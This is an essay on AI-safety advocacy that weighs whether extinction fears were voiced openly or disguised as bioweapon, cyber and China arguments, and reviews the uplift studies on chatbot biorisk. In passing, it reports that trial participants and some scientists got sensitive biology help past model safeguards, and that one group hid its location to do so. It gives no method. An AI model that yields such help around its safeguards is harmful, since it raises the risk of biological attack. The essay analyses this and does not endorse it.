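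A volunteer who had spent about a year at PauseAI, a campaign group, wrote on LessWrong that the indirect approach had failed there. The volunteer had expected people who joined for any reason to eventually accept the extinction argument, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The organizers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright got little attention. The volunteer now thinks PauseAI should put extinction first in everything it does, but admits to not knowing why the other appeals failed. PauseAI may have been the wrong group to make them, since other groups have built coalitions on nearer harms.

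Soares also thinks that a weak remedy makes the fear behind it look fake. When friends of his were drafting SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, he urged them to say openly that AI threatens extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. They wrote a milder bill. Soares later noticed Ted Cruz saying that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance saying that it would entrench the largest firms. He concluded that such politicians saw the bill as regulatory capture in an ordinary industry. He found this understandable, because the bill looked "fishy" when people who expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual safety reports.

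This understates the scope of SB 1047, which would also have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm. Legislators know that frightened people propose modest bills because those are the ones that pass. Blunt language doesn't prevent accusations of a hidden agenda either, since Sacks made one in reply to Jack Clark's essay describing AI as a "mysterious creature".

One of the bill's drafters drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares admits that the episode fits both theories. Shlegeris thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched to supporting it, since the companies and investors lobbying against the bill surely wouldn't have. Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, aimed openly at preventing extinction, not the same one with more restrictions. He remembers expecting that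 bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he concedes this may be hindsight.

### What moderates cost their blunter colleagues

Suppose a legislator consults ten experts on AI. Eight privately think everyone should stop building more powerful systems, but only two of them say so, and the rest of the ten recommend safety tests. He concludes that most experts consider tests sufficient and that the two are extremists. The six who kept their view private see how he treats the two and decide they were wise not to share it.

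Leahy and Alfour say that this happened with responsible scaling policies, under which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. They accuse many people in AI safety of loudly endorsing these policies while privately believing that the work would stop in a saner world. They say Dario Amodei then used the policies to make a moratorium sound like the most extreme position. They also say that people often told them they were in a minority. The Overton window is the range of opinions people can express without seeming unreasonable. Leahy and Alfour tell colleagues who feel trapped by it that "YOU ARE the Overton window".

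If they are right, comparing *p* × *E* with *C* is incomplete because it counts only the trust that the adviser herself loses. Moderated framing might be better for her and still make her blunter colleagues less credible. Leahy and Alfour accept that people who become publicly honest will suffer "a personal hit in the short term", so they want funders, research groups and the companies' safety teams to speak up together.

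The argument for stating extinction fears openly assumes that moderates secretly share those fears, and many don't. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, a 2026 essay that mostly favors candor, describes effective altruists as deeply split over the danger from AI, even when they seemed to agree. A LessWrong reader who put the risk nearer 25% than 90% explained their reluctance to simply demand a stop by pointing to leftists in Iran, who had confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime when much depended on how it ended. Someone who recommends safety tests for this reason isn't hiding their views.

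People also disagree about who has been candid. In 2026 Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, accused Anthropic and some people around Open Philanthropy of playing down their fears. The writer Scott Alexander replied that Amodei had openly given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Bensinger answered that Amodei had said this in response to an interviewer's question on stage, and that few outsiders would know what it meant. He proposed judging people by their average statement, with more weight on the statements they try hardest to publicize. This is a sensible test. It gives a good deal of weight to signing the 2023 statement on extinction, because the organizers advertised it, and little to a frank answer in the middle of a long interview. Bensinger also apologized for sounding harsher than he had meant, and accepted that many people at Open Philanthropy had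 reasonable views.

Moderates have the reverse complaint, that blunt colleagues make them look unreasonable. *tlevin's Shortform* calls this "poisoning the well" and says that effective people in Washington tend to look for small wins, which are hard to reverse and leave less to ask for later. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* gives the example of "Defund the Police". Some activists hoped the slogan would make moderate reforms seem centrist, but Republicans attached it to every Democrat they could, and it made those reforms harder to sell.

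The essay concludes that almost nobody can predict such effects, so people should usually say what they think and learn from the replies. That supports candor, but it also weakens Leahy and Alfour's case, because they confidently make the same kind of prediction when they claim that honesty would shift the window.

### Getting found out

Soares says the adviser's reasons for thinking bioweapons are a secondary issue will also make her argument about them look slightly "off". The legislator may decide that she is confused or hiding something, and in either case he will stop relying on her. If so, *p* is much higher than the chance of a newspaper investigation. But Soares names no legislator who saw through a bioweapons argument in this way. The adviser's argument also need not be weak just because she considers bioweapons secondary. She may think they could kill millions and still be more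 afraid of something that could kill everyone.

He made a better argument on LessWrong. If the adviser wants more than a bioweapons law, she will have to come back next year and say that AI is on course to kill everyone, and the legislator will want to know why she didn't mention it before. An adviser who plans to raise extinction gradually is therefore planning to reveal that she held it back. The legislator will probably mind hearing this from her less than reading it in the newspaper, but he will still have reason to reconsider what she first told him.

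*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue written in response to Leahy and Alfour, discusses how much trust an advocate would lose if people caught her hiding her connections. The participants were Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, and Olivia, who had worked at Conjecture and then moved to Washington. Habryka feared that the damage would be almost permanent, because people can't easily tell whether someone has stopped hiding things. He imagined a McCarthy-like reaction against effective altruists in the American and British governments.

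Habryka sympathized with people who leave out extinction because it takes too long to explain, but he objected to people who ask their friends not to mention their beliefs or connections. Olivia said that a few people in AI governance had asked her to play down their friendship. Habryka also recalled a senator asking RAND's Jason Matheny how likely apocalyptic risks from AI were and how soon they might arrive. Matheny said he didn't know. Habryka thought this answer was deliberately evasive, though it may also have been true.

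Both were glad Politico had written about the network. Olivia wished people had disclosed these things themselves, but thought the publicity had so far hindered their work "very little". This suggests that *E* was small, at least at first. But she said this before Cruz's letter about RAND and before Sacks's attacks, when it was too early to know.

### Who was listening

Soares's best evidence that people are ready for blunt warnings is the praise his book received before publication. He openly reports that few famous strangers replied to his emails and that most elected officials declined to comment. But of the about seven national security professionals he approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. One LessWrong reader was only moderately convinced, because authors choose the most flattering quotations.

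Seven people is a small sample, and praising a book doesn't commit anyone to supporting a law. At the time, the members of Congress who had praised it privately wouldn't do so in public. The most useful endorsement for the adviser may be the qualified one from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center. He doubted that AI was heading toward human extinction but still wanted precautions against the worst outcomes. So she could state her fear to a skeptic and still gain an ally.

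Soares's stories about meetings are harder to assess. He naturally remembers the official who agreed with him, and officials who dismiss his views probably don't meet with him. He is also an unusual messenger because he leads an institute known for this view, while a fellow in a Senate office has to keep the goodwill of the people she works for. Shlegeris thought bluntness might just suit Soares's personality, but said it might also be good advice for most of the people they both knew.

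Stating extinction fears openly may work better on some audiences than on others. Alfour reported in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that 112 of the more than 150 British lawmakers his group had briefed supported its campaign on extinction risk. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* accepts that such briefings work but argues that extinction is the wrong way to win over the public. It cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while warnings about existential risk became more common. The warnings evidently didn't prevent the fall, though they may have had nothing to do with it.

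Candor may also have become easier. One LessWrong reader, who had met strong resistance to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI", in a report written mostly in 2023, thought that honesty and effectiveness had conflicted then but no longer did by 2025. The friend who worked on SB 1047 similarly said that courage working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023. Soares says that congressional staffers were already receptive in the summer of 2023, and gives blunt speakers some credit for the change since then. Shlegeris attributes the change almost entirely to AI getting better. Who is right hardly matters for an adviser deciding what to say today, because *C* has fallen in either case, but it matters much more for judging the people who talked about bioweapons in 2023.

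The adviser might still worry that stating a probability of doom would end the meeting. Olivia had heard secondhand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after hearing about existential risk, and other staffers told her that the subject would be poorly received. Soares doesn't think the adviser needs to start with a number. He complains that people in AI safety sound unsure because they are thinking about whether the risk is 25% or 90%, even though they are quite sure that the race to build superintelligence is reckless. He suggests stating the belief plainly to a senator, telling him he doesn't have to agree, offering to explain it whenever he is interested, and working with him in the meantime where their interests overlap. That would take about a minute of a half-hour meeting, and the adviser could spend the rest on bioweapons.

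## Was the biosecurity argument a pretext?

The legislator can also ask whether the adviser had good evidence for what she told him about bioweapons. In late 2023, a writer using the name 1a3orn argued in the essay *Propaganda or Science?* that people making claims like hers lacked good evidence. The essay is still the best case for calling the bioweapons argument a pretext.

1a3orn followed up everything that one policy paper cited on biological risk. The paper, from a research institute called the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argued that some powerful models would be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn wanted its sources to show both that chatbots gave people information they couldn't easily get from a search engine or a textbook, and that a lack of information, rather than of materials or skill, stopped people from making bioweapons.

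1a3orn judged that none of them did. Some were openly speculative. Others were statements by Anthropic about tests whose data nobody outside the company could see. The only experiment was an exercise at MIT in which students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The students got a good deal of information within an hour, but no other students tried the same task without a chatbot.

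The exercise still reached a large audience. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, *Science* reported on it, many more reports followed, and these helped alert policymakers at the highest levels. Before a summit in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, warned that AI could make it easier to build biological weapons.

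The missing comparison matters because nobody can work out a chatbot's uplift from its users' success rate alone. Suppose 100 students use a chatbot and 40 of them find what they were looking for, while another 100 use only a search engine. If 38 of the second group succeed, the chatbot has helped about two students in a hundred. If only 10 succeed, it has quadrupled the success rate. The second group is the control group, and researchers assign students to the two groups at random so that the most able don't all end up in one.

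1a3orn also noted that Open Philanthropy had funded most of the organizations in this chain of citations, including GovAI and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit where two of the student exercise's authors worked. Open Philanthropy may have sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous and failed to notice that its grantees' experiments couldn't answer the question. Or it may have wanted a respectable citation for a policy it already favored, and got one. 1a3orn thought the truth might lie somewhere between the two.

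### What the researchers conceded

SecureBio had just published a second study, also without a control group, in which people with some training in biology questioned an open model. In a long reply to 1a3orn, one of its authors agreed that a comparison with Google would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had considered one and decided against it. The author also agreed that the study did not show that existing open models made bioterrorism more likely.

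The author's real concern was future models, which would be less like a search engine and more like a cheap tutor. The author asked whether skeptics would bet that chatbots would do almost nothing for drug research over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons research should be different. GovAI's paper had likewise said in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were too risky.

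1a3orn was not satisfied, because the GovAI paper seemed to describe the danger of models from an indefinite future but recommend policy steps to take soon. One good reason to act early is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But that reason doesn't depend on experiments with today's chatbots, so it is fair to ask what the experiments were for. The SecureBio author answered that officials often found the argument clearer with a demonstration. That justifies running a demonstration, but not letting people cite it as a measurement.

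Another SecureBio employee pointed out that biosecurity researchers can't publish some of their evidence because it might help an attacker. 1a3orn accepted this but thought that anyone who wants laws based on secret evidence must be "absolutely above reproach" in their public reasoning. The public reasoning in 2023 did not meet that standard. Deborah Raji had complained that the supposedly dangerous information could be found with a Google search, and nobody had yet published an experiment that could show she was wrong.

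### Two null results in early 2024

The first proper comparisons supported the skeptics. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a RAND study in which small teams spent up to seven weeks planning a biological attack on paper. Some teams had the internet and a chatbot, and others had only the internet. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. RAND concluded that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

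OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students in much the same way. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' scores by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Differences that small could easily have arisen by chance.

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) warned against treating either study as conclusive. RAND's study had only 15 groups of three people, and they used public chatbots that often refused to help, though a determined attacker might get around those refusals. Both studies are now outdated anyway, because they tested models that are several generations old.

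### Anthropic's stricter safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. *AI and biological risk* describes the two main thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI both use for biological risk. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can substantially help people with, say, an undergraduate science background make or obtain dangerous weapons, and the higher one if it can substantially help experts develop new kinds of threat. The safeguards on Opus 4 were for the lower threshold.

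The biosecurity argument rested partly on trials in which novices tried to plan how to acquire a bioweapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) says these trials showed notable uplift. It also criticizes earlier uplift studies for using as few as eight to ten people, and Anthropic's for testing one model at a time. Two months before the release, Anthropic had reported that even the best plan from an earlier trial contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The novice trials were better evidence than the student exercise because they included a comparison, but they were small and run by a company with an interest in the result.

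### Four times better at a desk, no better at a bench

Zhang and colleagues, who worked mainly at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, then ran a larger study. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with chatbots outscored experts without them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

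This answers the first of 1a3orn's questions fairly well. Chatbots now give novices a lot that they don't find with a search engine. But solving problems at a desk is different from doing laboratory work, and 1a3orn also asked whether a lack of information was what held people back.

The same month, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of that. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site had 153 people with almost no laboratory experience work for eight weeks with harmless materials. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and chatbots with their safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

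People who quote this result often leave out how uncertain it is. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if chatbots had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74, which would mean chatbots made success less likely, to 2.62. People with chatbots also tended to get further through each task before they stopped. So the trial makes a very large uplift from those models unlikely, but not a moderate one.

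In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) dispute the natural conclusion that novices lacked hands-on skill, which no chatbot can supply. On one task, the original records suggested that 56 people in the chatbot group had got the planning right, yet only 12 completed the task. According to participants' notebooks, however, only 29 had followed a workable plan in their last attempt, and the chatbots had frequently given bad advice. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%.

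Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect future trials could find more uplift. They may well be right, but the prediction comes from an organization that has warned about this danger for years, and nobody has published a repeat of the trial with current models.

### Where the evidence stands at the end of 2026

Chatbots clearly help novices with the written and computational parts of biology. No large controlled trial has shown that they help novices finish the laboratory work, but the only large one used models that are now more than a year old.

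There is less evidence about trained people, who may matter more. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (February 2026) reported that most of the biosecurity experts interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. A disgruntled researcher with a doctorate already has hands-on laboratory skills. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks when they used a model and 0.37 when they had only the internet, although even their best plans were not fully workable.

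In September 2026 Anthropic also disclosed five cases from real use. According to Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), the users hid which countries they were in while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported that the users were scientists and that Anthropic had blocked them. These cases show that some trained people want this kind of help and will hide where they are to get it, but they don't show whether the scientists were building weapons or how much Claude would have added to what they could already do.

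Company tests have improved, but they still don't measure the chance of an attack. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's newest model had to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow by itself, using harmless organisms. Turner, who has worked in or near biodefense for about 15 years, wrote another article, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), about how far such tests are from an estimate of real-world risk.

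### Whether weak results changed anyone's mind

Someone using biosecurity as a pretext would likely hold the same position whatever the studies found, but some people in effective altruism did respond to the null results. The person who posted *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* on the movement's forum had shared earlier, more alarming claims in its newsletter, and thought it "important to boost this negative result". This is only one person, but someone protecting a pretext would have kept quiet about the result.

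Better evidence comes from a survey that recorded people's views before and after the Active Site trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 people with strong records as forecasters to predict the result. The median prediction was that 27% of the chatbot group and 12% of the other group would finish. The respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage.

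Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of that risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimate covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people, neither of which the trial had tested, so even a large surprise could reasonably change it only a little. The forecasters also gave estimates for the case where a repeat of the trial found that chatbots made novices five times as likely to succeed, and the median was 0.7%. Evidence therefore affected these forecasters' estimates, but they were not campaigners, and the survey can't show how campaigners would have answered.

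SecureBio's position has changed less. In October 2026, eight months after the trial's results came out, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argued that society shouldn't rely on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest route to harm needs only basic skills. The companies have grown more worried over the same period. Transformer reported that OpenAI had described one model in December 2025 as "on the cusp" of helping novices do severe biological harm.

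SecureBio said in 2023 that its concern was future models. Someone who expects models to become dangerous later has no reason to drop that concern when an early one turns out to be harmless, though keeping it can look like the stubbornness that the test is meant to catch. However, this year's experiment can't disprove a claim about next year's model, so such a claim is useful only if it includes a date and a number that later results can be checked against.

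After seeing the result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with chatbots would finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study from July 2025, had asked 46 experts how particular abilities would change the risk. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if models had several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. If a trial with the latest models again found no uplift, and SecureBio carried on as before, the charge of pretext would be much stronger.

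### Who paid for the null results

A funder that wanted only a talking point would probably avoid paying for research that might undermine it. Open Philanthropy funded RAND, and less than a year later RAND published the result that critics of the bioweapons argument liked best. 1a3orn noted that a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy had also funded, had argued in a paper that knowledge was not the main obstacle to making a bioweapon. Almost nobody in the movement seemed to have discussed that paper, so it is evidence that Open Philanthropy tolerated disagreement, but not that anyone listened to it.

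The Active Site trial is the clearest case. The Frontier Model Forum (an AI industry body), Sentinel Bio (a biosecurity funder) and the Packard Foundation funded it. Active Site registered its main measure of success in advance, and the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Most forecasters expected the trial to find substantial uplift, and the funders may have too, but they still took a real risk of embarrassment.

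SecureBio's record has also improved. Critics attacked it in 2023 for leaving out a control group, and its researchers later helped run the study by Zhang and colleagues, which had one. It would have been better still if the controlled studies had come before the policy papers.

### Remedies that fit the danger

Supporting limits on open models is weak evidence of what someone really fears, because the limits would suit both people afraid of bioweapons and people afraid of a disobedient machine. The same is true of testing models before release, which the adviser's bill requires. SecureBio's second study recommended making developers liable for catastrophes and requiring them to buy insurance. This is milder than a ban, although 1a3orn thought it would amount to one in practice.

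Checks on orders for synthetic DNA are more revealing because they are aimed only at biology. The 2023 executive order that RAND staff helped to draft required them for researchers with federal funding. According to Transformer, President Trump rescinded that order before the requirement took effect, then issued another that would have extended the checks to researchers without federal funding, but the new rules were not issued by the deadline. In February 2026 Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a Senate bill to require the checks.

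GovAI, whose earlier paper 1a3orn had thoroughly criticized, has since published *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, which recommends that policymakers pay more attention to ordinary laboratory accidents. A group that was only pretending to care about biology would probably have little reason to publish this.

David Manheim, who runs a nonprofit concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that the great majority of what should be done about biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Steph Batalis of CSET, the Georgetown center that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed. A legislator who in 2023 had heard about bioweapons only from people who wanted to license AI companies might reasonably have wondered why they didn't spend more time on DNA synthesis.

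Transformer also points out that creating the new organisms experts fear most would require specialized biological design software, most of which is open and has no safeguards. Rules for chatbots would not affect that software. Kaelber observes that Anthropic's five cases intensified the debate over whether to slow AI down in general, a very broad remedy for a problem in biology.

### Specialists outside AI safety

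Independent specialists are hard to find, partly because Open Philanthropy has funded so much of biosecurity. Those with the least connection to AI safety disagree with one another. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' article on apathy and hyperbole, which the State Department's arms-control bureau sponsored, called the risk "hypothetical" and argued that the skill needed to handle living organisms was a greater barrier than obtaining them. But it acknowledged that AI might help violent people find information, and it called for a more structured assessment rather than less attention.

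Céline Gounder, a physician, wrote that she was "very, very worried" about the five cases. In *Anthropic report* (2026), she complained about gaps in AI rules, DNA screening and the regulation of risky research. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reported that quite a few scientists think existing precautions are enough. In October the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes as backed by up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. Governments can be wrong about threats, but they rarely spend on that scale to support a pretext for someone else's fear of extinction.

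The virologists in Parry's survey had the most practical knowledge and made the worst predictions. Their median guess was that 40% of novices with chatbots would finish, and 30% of those without. So they were worried, but mostly because they thought beginners would do well even without chatbots. Few of them can have got that idea from the AI safety movement.

### Too early, but not necessarily insincere

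This evidence fits badly with a pretext. People who shared the extinction fear published results that hurt their case, supported remedies that only make sense for biology, and had a worry that outsiders shared. The evidence fits better with lax standards. In 2023 many of them already believed that AI would make bioweapons easier to build, so they were not demanding enough about the evidence, and neither was their funder.

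The adviser could have sincerely believed her claim whether or not the evidence supported it. If she told the legislator in 2023 that chatbots were already giving terrorists a serious advantage, she had no good evidence. If she told him that they might do so within a few years, that was a reasonable forecast, which the desk studies have since made more plausible.

She could also have said either thing in bad faith. Suppose she noticed that the student exercise lacked a control group but cited it anyway because it frightened people. The later studies wouldn't make her honest in 2023, even if they proved her right. Nor would null results show that a colleague had lied if she believed the exercise when she cited it. To tell the two women apart, the legislator would need to know what each thought of the exercise at the time, and he won't find that in any trial.

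## Were the cyber and national-security arguments a cover?

The adviser could also have frightened the legislator by saying that China would use American chips to build a stronger military, or that AI would soon help criminals hack into hospitals and power stations. Both arguments were easier to make in Washington than one about extinction, and critics have called both a cover.

### Chip controls as a brake on AI

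Training a leading AI model takes a huge number of specialized chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and later tightened the rules several times. Some critics suspect that people who feared AI itself pitched these rules to Washington as a way to beat China.

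The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the chips it needs. AI safety researchers popularized this idea. One influential discussion was a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, co-written by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. At first the researchers wanted to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, but around 2021 the focus began to narrow to China. Former staff of CSET, a Georgetown center funded by Open Philanthropy, then drove the policy from inside the White House and the Commerce Department.

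Davis's Jacobin article *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) had already accused CSET of directing the 2022 controls. *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, also by Davis, named several former CSET staff who had promoted the controls and still held government jobs in early 2025. Some of these links are well documented. The Washington Examiner noted that Semafor had called Ben Buchanan, who came to the White House from CSET, "one of the key architects" of the restrictions. It also reported that Jason Matheny told a RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls".

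Nvidia turned the suspicion into a lobbying message. In September 2025 it told Tom's Hardware that Biden's last chip rule, which limited exports worldwide, was "based on doomer science fiction" (*'Doomer science fiction'*, 2025). Congress was then considering the GAIN AI Act, a bill to put American customers first. Its sponsor, Republican Senator Jim Banks, called it an "America First amendment". *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China* reported that Nvidia blamed this bill on "doomers" too, and that the company could make as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the next year.

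The clearest example of someone supporting chip controls for reasons he doesn't share is Zvi Mowshowitz, who later criticized Anthropic's draft bill. A LessWrong commenter explained that Mowshowitz thinks nobody should be building superintelligence soon, but was writing for people who want America to build it before China does. He therefore argued that limiting chip exports would serve that goal.

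This is a fair way to argue. If you want to win a race, you shouldn't sell your rival an engine, whatever your adviser thinks of racing. Mowshowitz would be deceiving people if he pretended to want America to win, but he is open about his fears. *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of his newsletter, has a section headed "Other People Are Not As Worried About AI Killing Everyone".

Another LessWrong reader thought it was good when the American government harmed its own interests on AI, and that "we should not be risking interrupting them". Someone who believed this while advising a senator on how to beat China would fit the accusation exactly. But a forum comment doesn't show that any such adviser exists.

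A ban on chip sales to China would also be an odd way to secretly slow all AI development, because the chips China can't buy are available to the American companies closest to building superintelligence. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the GAIN AI Act for this reason, saying that every advanced chip sold abroad was one the country could not use "to accelerate American R&D".

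Someone who fears extinction could still have a good reason to support the controls. If American companies are far ahead, they can slow down for safety without China overtaking them. An adviser who supports the controls for this reason should tell the legislator, because the legislator may want the lead so that America can go faster.

### Hawks who want America to go faster

Many supporters of chip controls show no sign of wanting to slow American AI. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that both parties in Congress welcomed the controls and that Republicans wanted more. In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, former National Security Council official David Feith said that America "must win the AI race with China". He argued that chip controls fit well with light regulation at home, and compared selling chips to China to selling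 rockets to the Soviet Union, which America would not have done. He cited an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, and he wanted to preserve that American lead.

FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group, wrote approvingly that Chinese technology founders see limited computing power as "the main brake on scaling and innovation". TIME quoted a supporter of Biden's last chip rule who thought it mattered a lot that the United States "gets there before China", where "there" means AI that can match people at most tasks.

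Critics are right that the chip controls were never really about chips, but hawks say so themselves. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the mainstream security think tank CSIS, explains that the controls "are not primarily about semiconductors" but about advanced AI. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* went further in February 2026, arguing that without a clear path to superintelligence, the drawbacks of strict controls might outweigh their benefits. So a hawk and someone who fears extinction may both support the controls because they expect extremely powerful AI soon, while disagreeing about whether America should build it.

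Banks is a harder case because a Horizon fellow was working in his office when it drafted letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia's relationship with China. The fellow may well have influenced this work. But Republican senators in 2025 were often suspicious of China without any influence from effective altruists.

The hawks' support shows that the national-security case doesn't depend on a fear of extinction, but some people who make the case may still not believe it. The adviser might privately think that competition with China is a foolish reason to act on AI, yet find it useful that so many senators think it is a good one.

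### The look-alike posts about the AI OVERWATCH Act

The GAIN AI Act passed the Senate, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to Lawfare. In December 2025 Representative Brian Mast, a Republican, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to hostile countries, much as it can with arms sales.

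On January 15, 2026, the day after President Trump formally approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, conservative influencers began attacking this little-known bill. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026) compared posts from about a dozen accounts. Seven said the bill would "strip" Trump of power or control, and two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two made the same rare typing error, writing "AI" with a lowercase L in place of the capital I, which suggests that they copied from the same text. Some presented the bill as a Democratic project, although Mast and every cosponsor were Republicans. David Sacks, then at the White House, shared one of the misleading posts with the comment "Correct".

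Model Republic isn't a neutral observer, because it belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies' lobbying. But its article quoted the posts at length, and the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, also described them as "near-identical". The article admitted that it had no proof of payment and that like-minded people might have shared talking points. Nvidia, the most obvious beneficiary, did not respond to Model Republic's questions.

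The shared typing error is good evidence that the posts came from a common script, but it doesn't show who wrote it. The evidence about CSET and RAND, which consists of jobs, grants and published opinions, doesn't show that hawks were following a script. One of the posts, by Laura Loomer, warned that the bill's support in the media came largely from "Never-Trumpers", former Biden staff and Dario Amodei. The campaign may therefore have been hiding its own organizers while accusing others of a hidden agenda.

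### From "safety" to "security"

Governments were changing their vocabulary too. On February 14, 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work "won't change".

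Ten days after the name change, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that risks might come not only from people misusing AI but "from the models themselves", and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. The new name emphasized security, which could look like an attempt to hide a fear of uncontrollable AI behind more respectable fears, but anyone could read about that fear in the statement.

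In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made its own hidden-agenda charge, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Under the same announcement, the center was to test AI for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, so Lutnick evidently did not think these dangers were only a guise. MacKenzie's press release for Carson's group, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted Carson welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

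Some people concluded that advocates should change their vocabulary too. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, warned them not to expect much from this. He imagined Paul, a "head of AI security", going to Congress to warn about open models and loss of control. People soon notice that he looks a lot like Saul, the "head of AI safety" they already know. When they ask Paul what the difference is, his answer "cannot be 'security sounds great to Republicans'".

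A reader who agreed with Leicht still wanted to talk about security, but to use the word for the larger fear of AI escaping human control. The reader argued that an AI that might do so threatens the state itself and is "a potential adversary in its own right". An advocate who says this to a senator is talking about security without hiding anything. But the argument sounds almost as strange as a warning about extinction, so it may not win over many of the people whom the security language is meant to reassure.

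### The danger of encouraging a race

When someone who fears extinction talks about China, looking insincere is a smaller risk than having the argument used against safety rules. Suppose the adviser persuades the legislator that America must stay ahead, and he votes for chip controls, as she hoped. The next year he votes against safety tests for American models, quoting her argument and saying the tests would slow the country down. Sacks and Ted Cruz have both used competition with China as a reason to oppose AI regulation.

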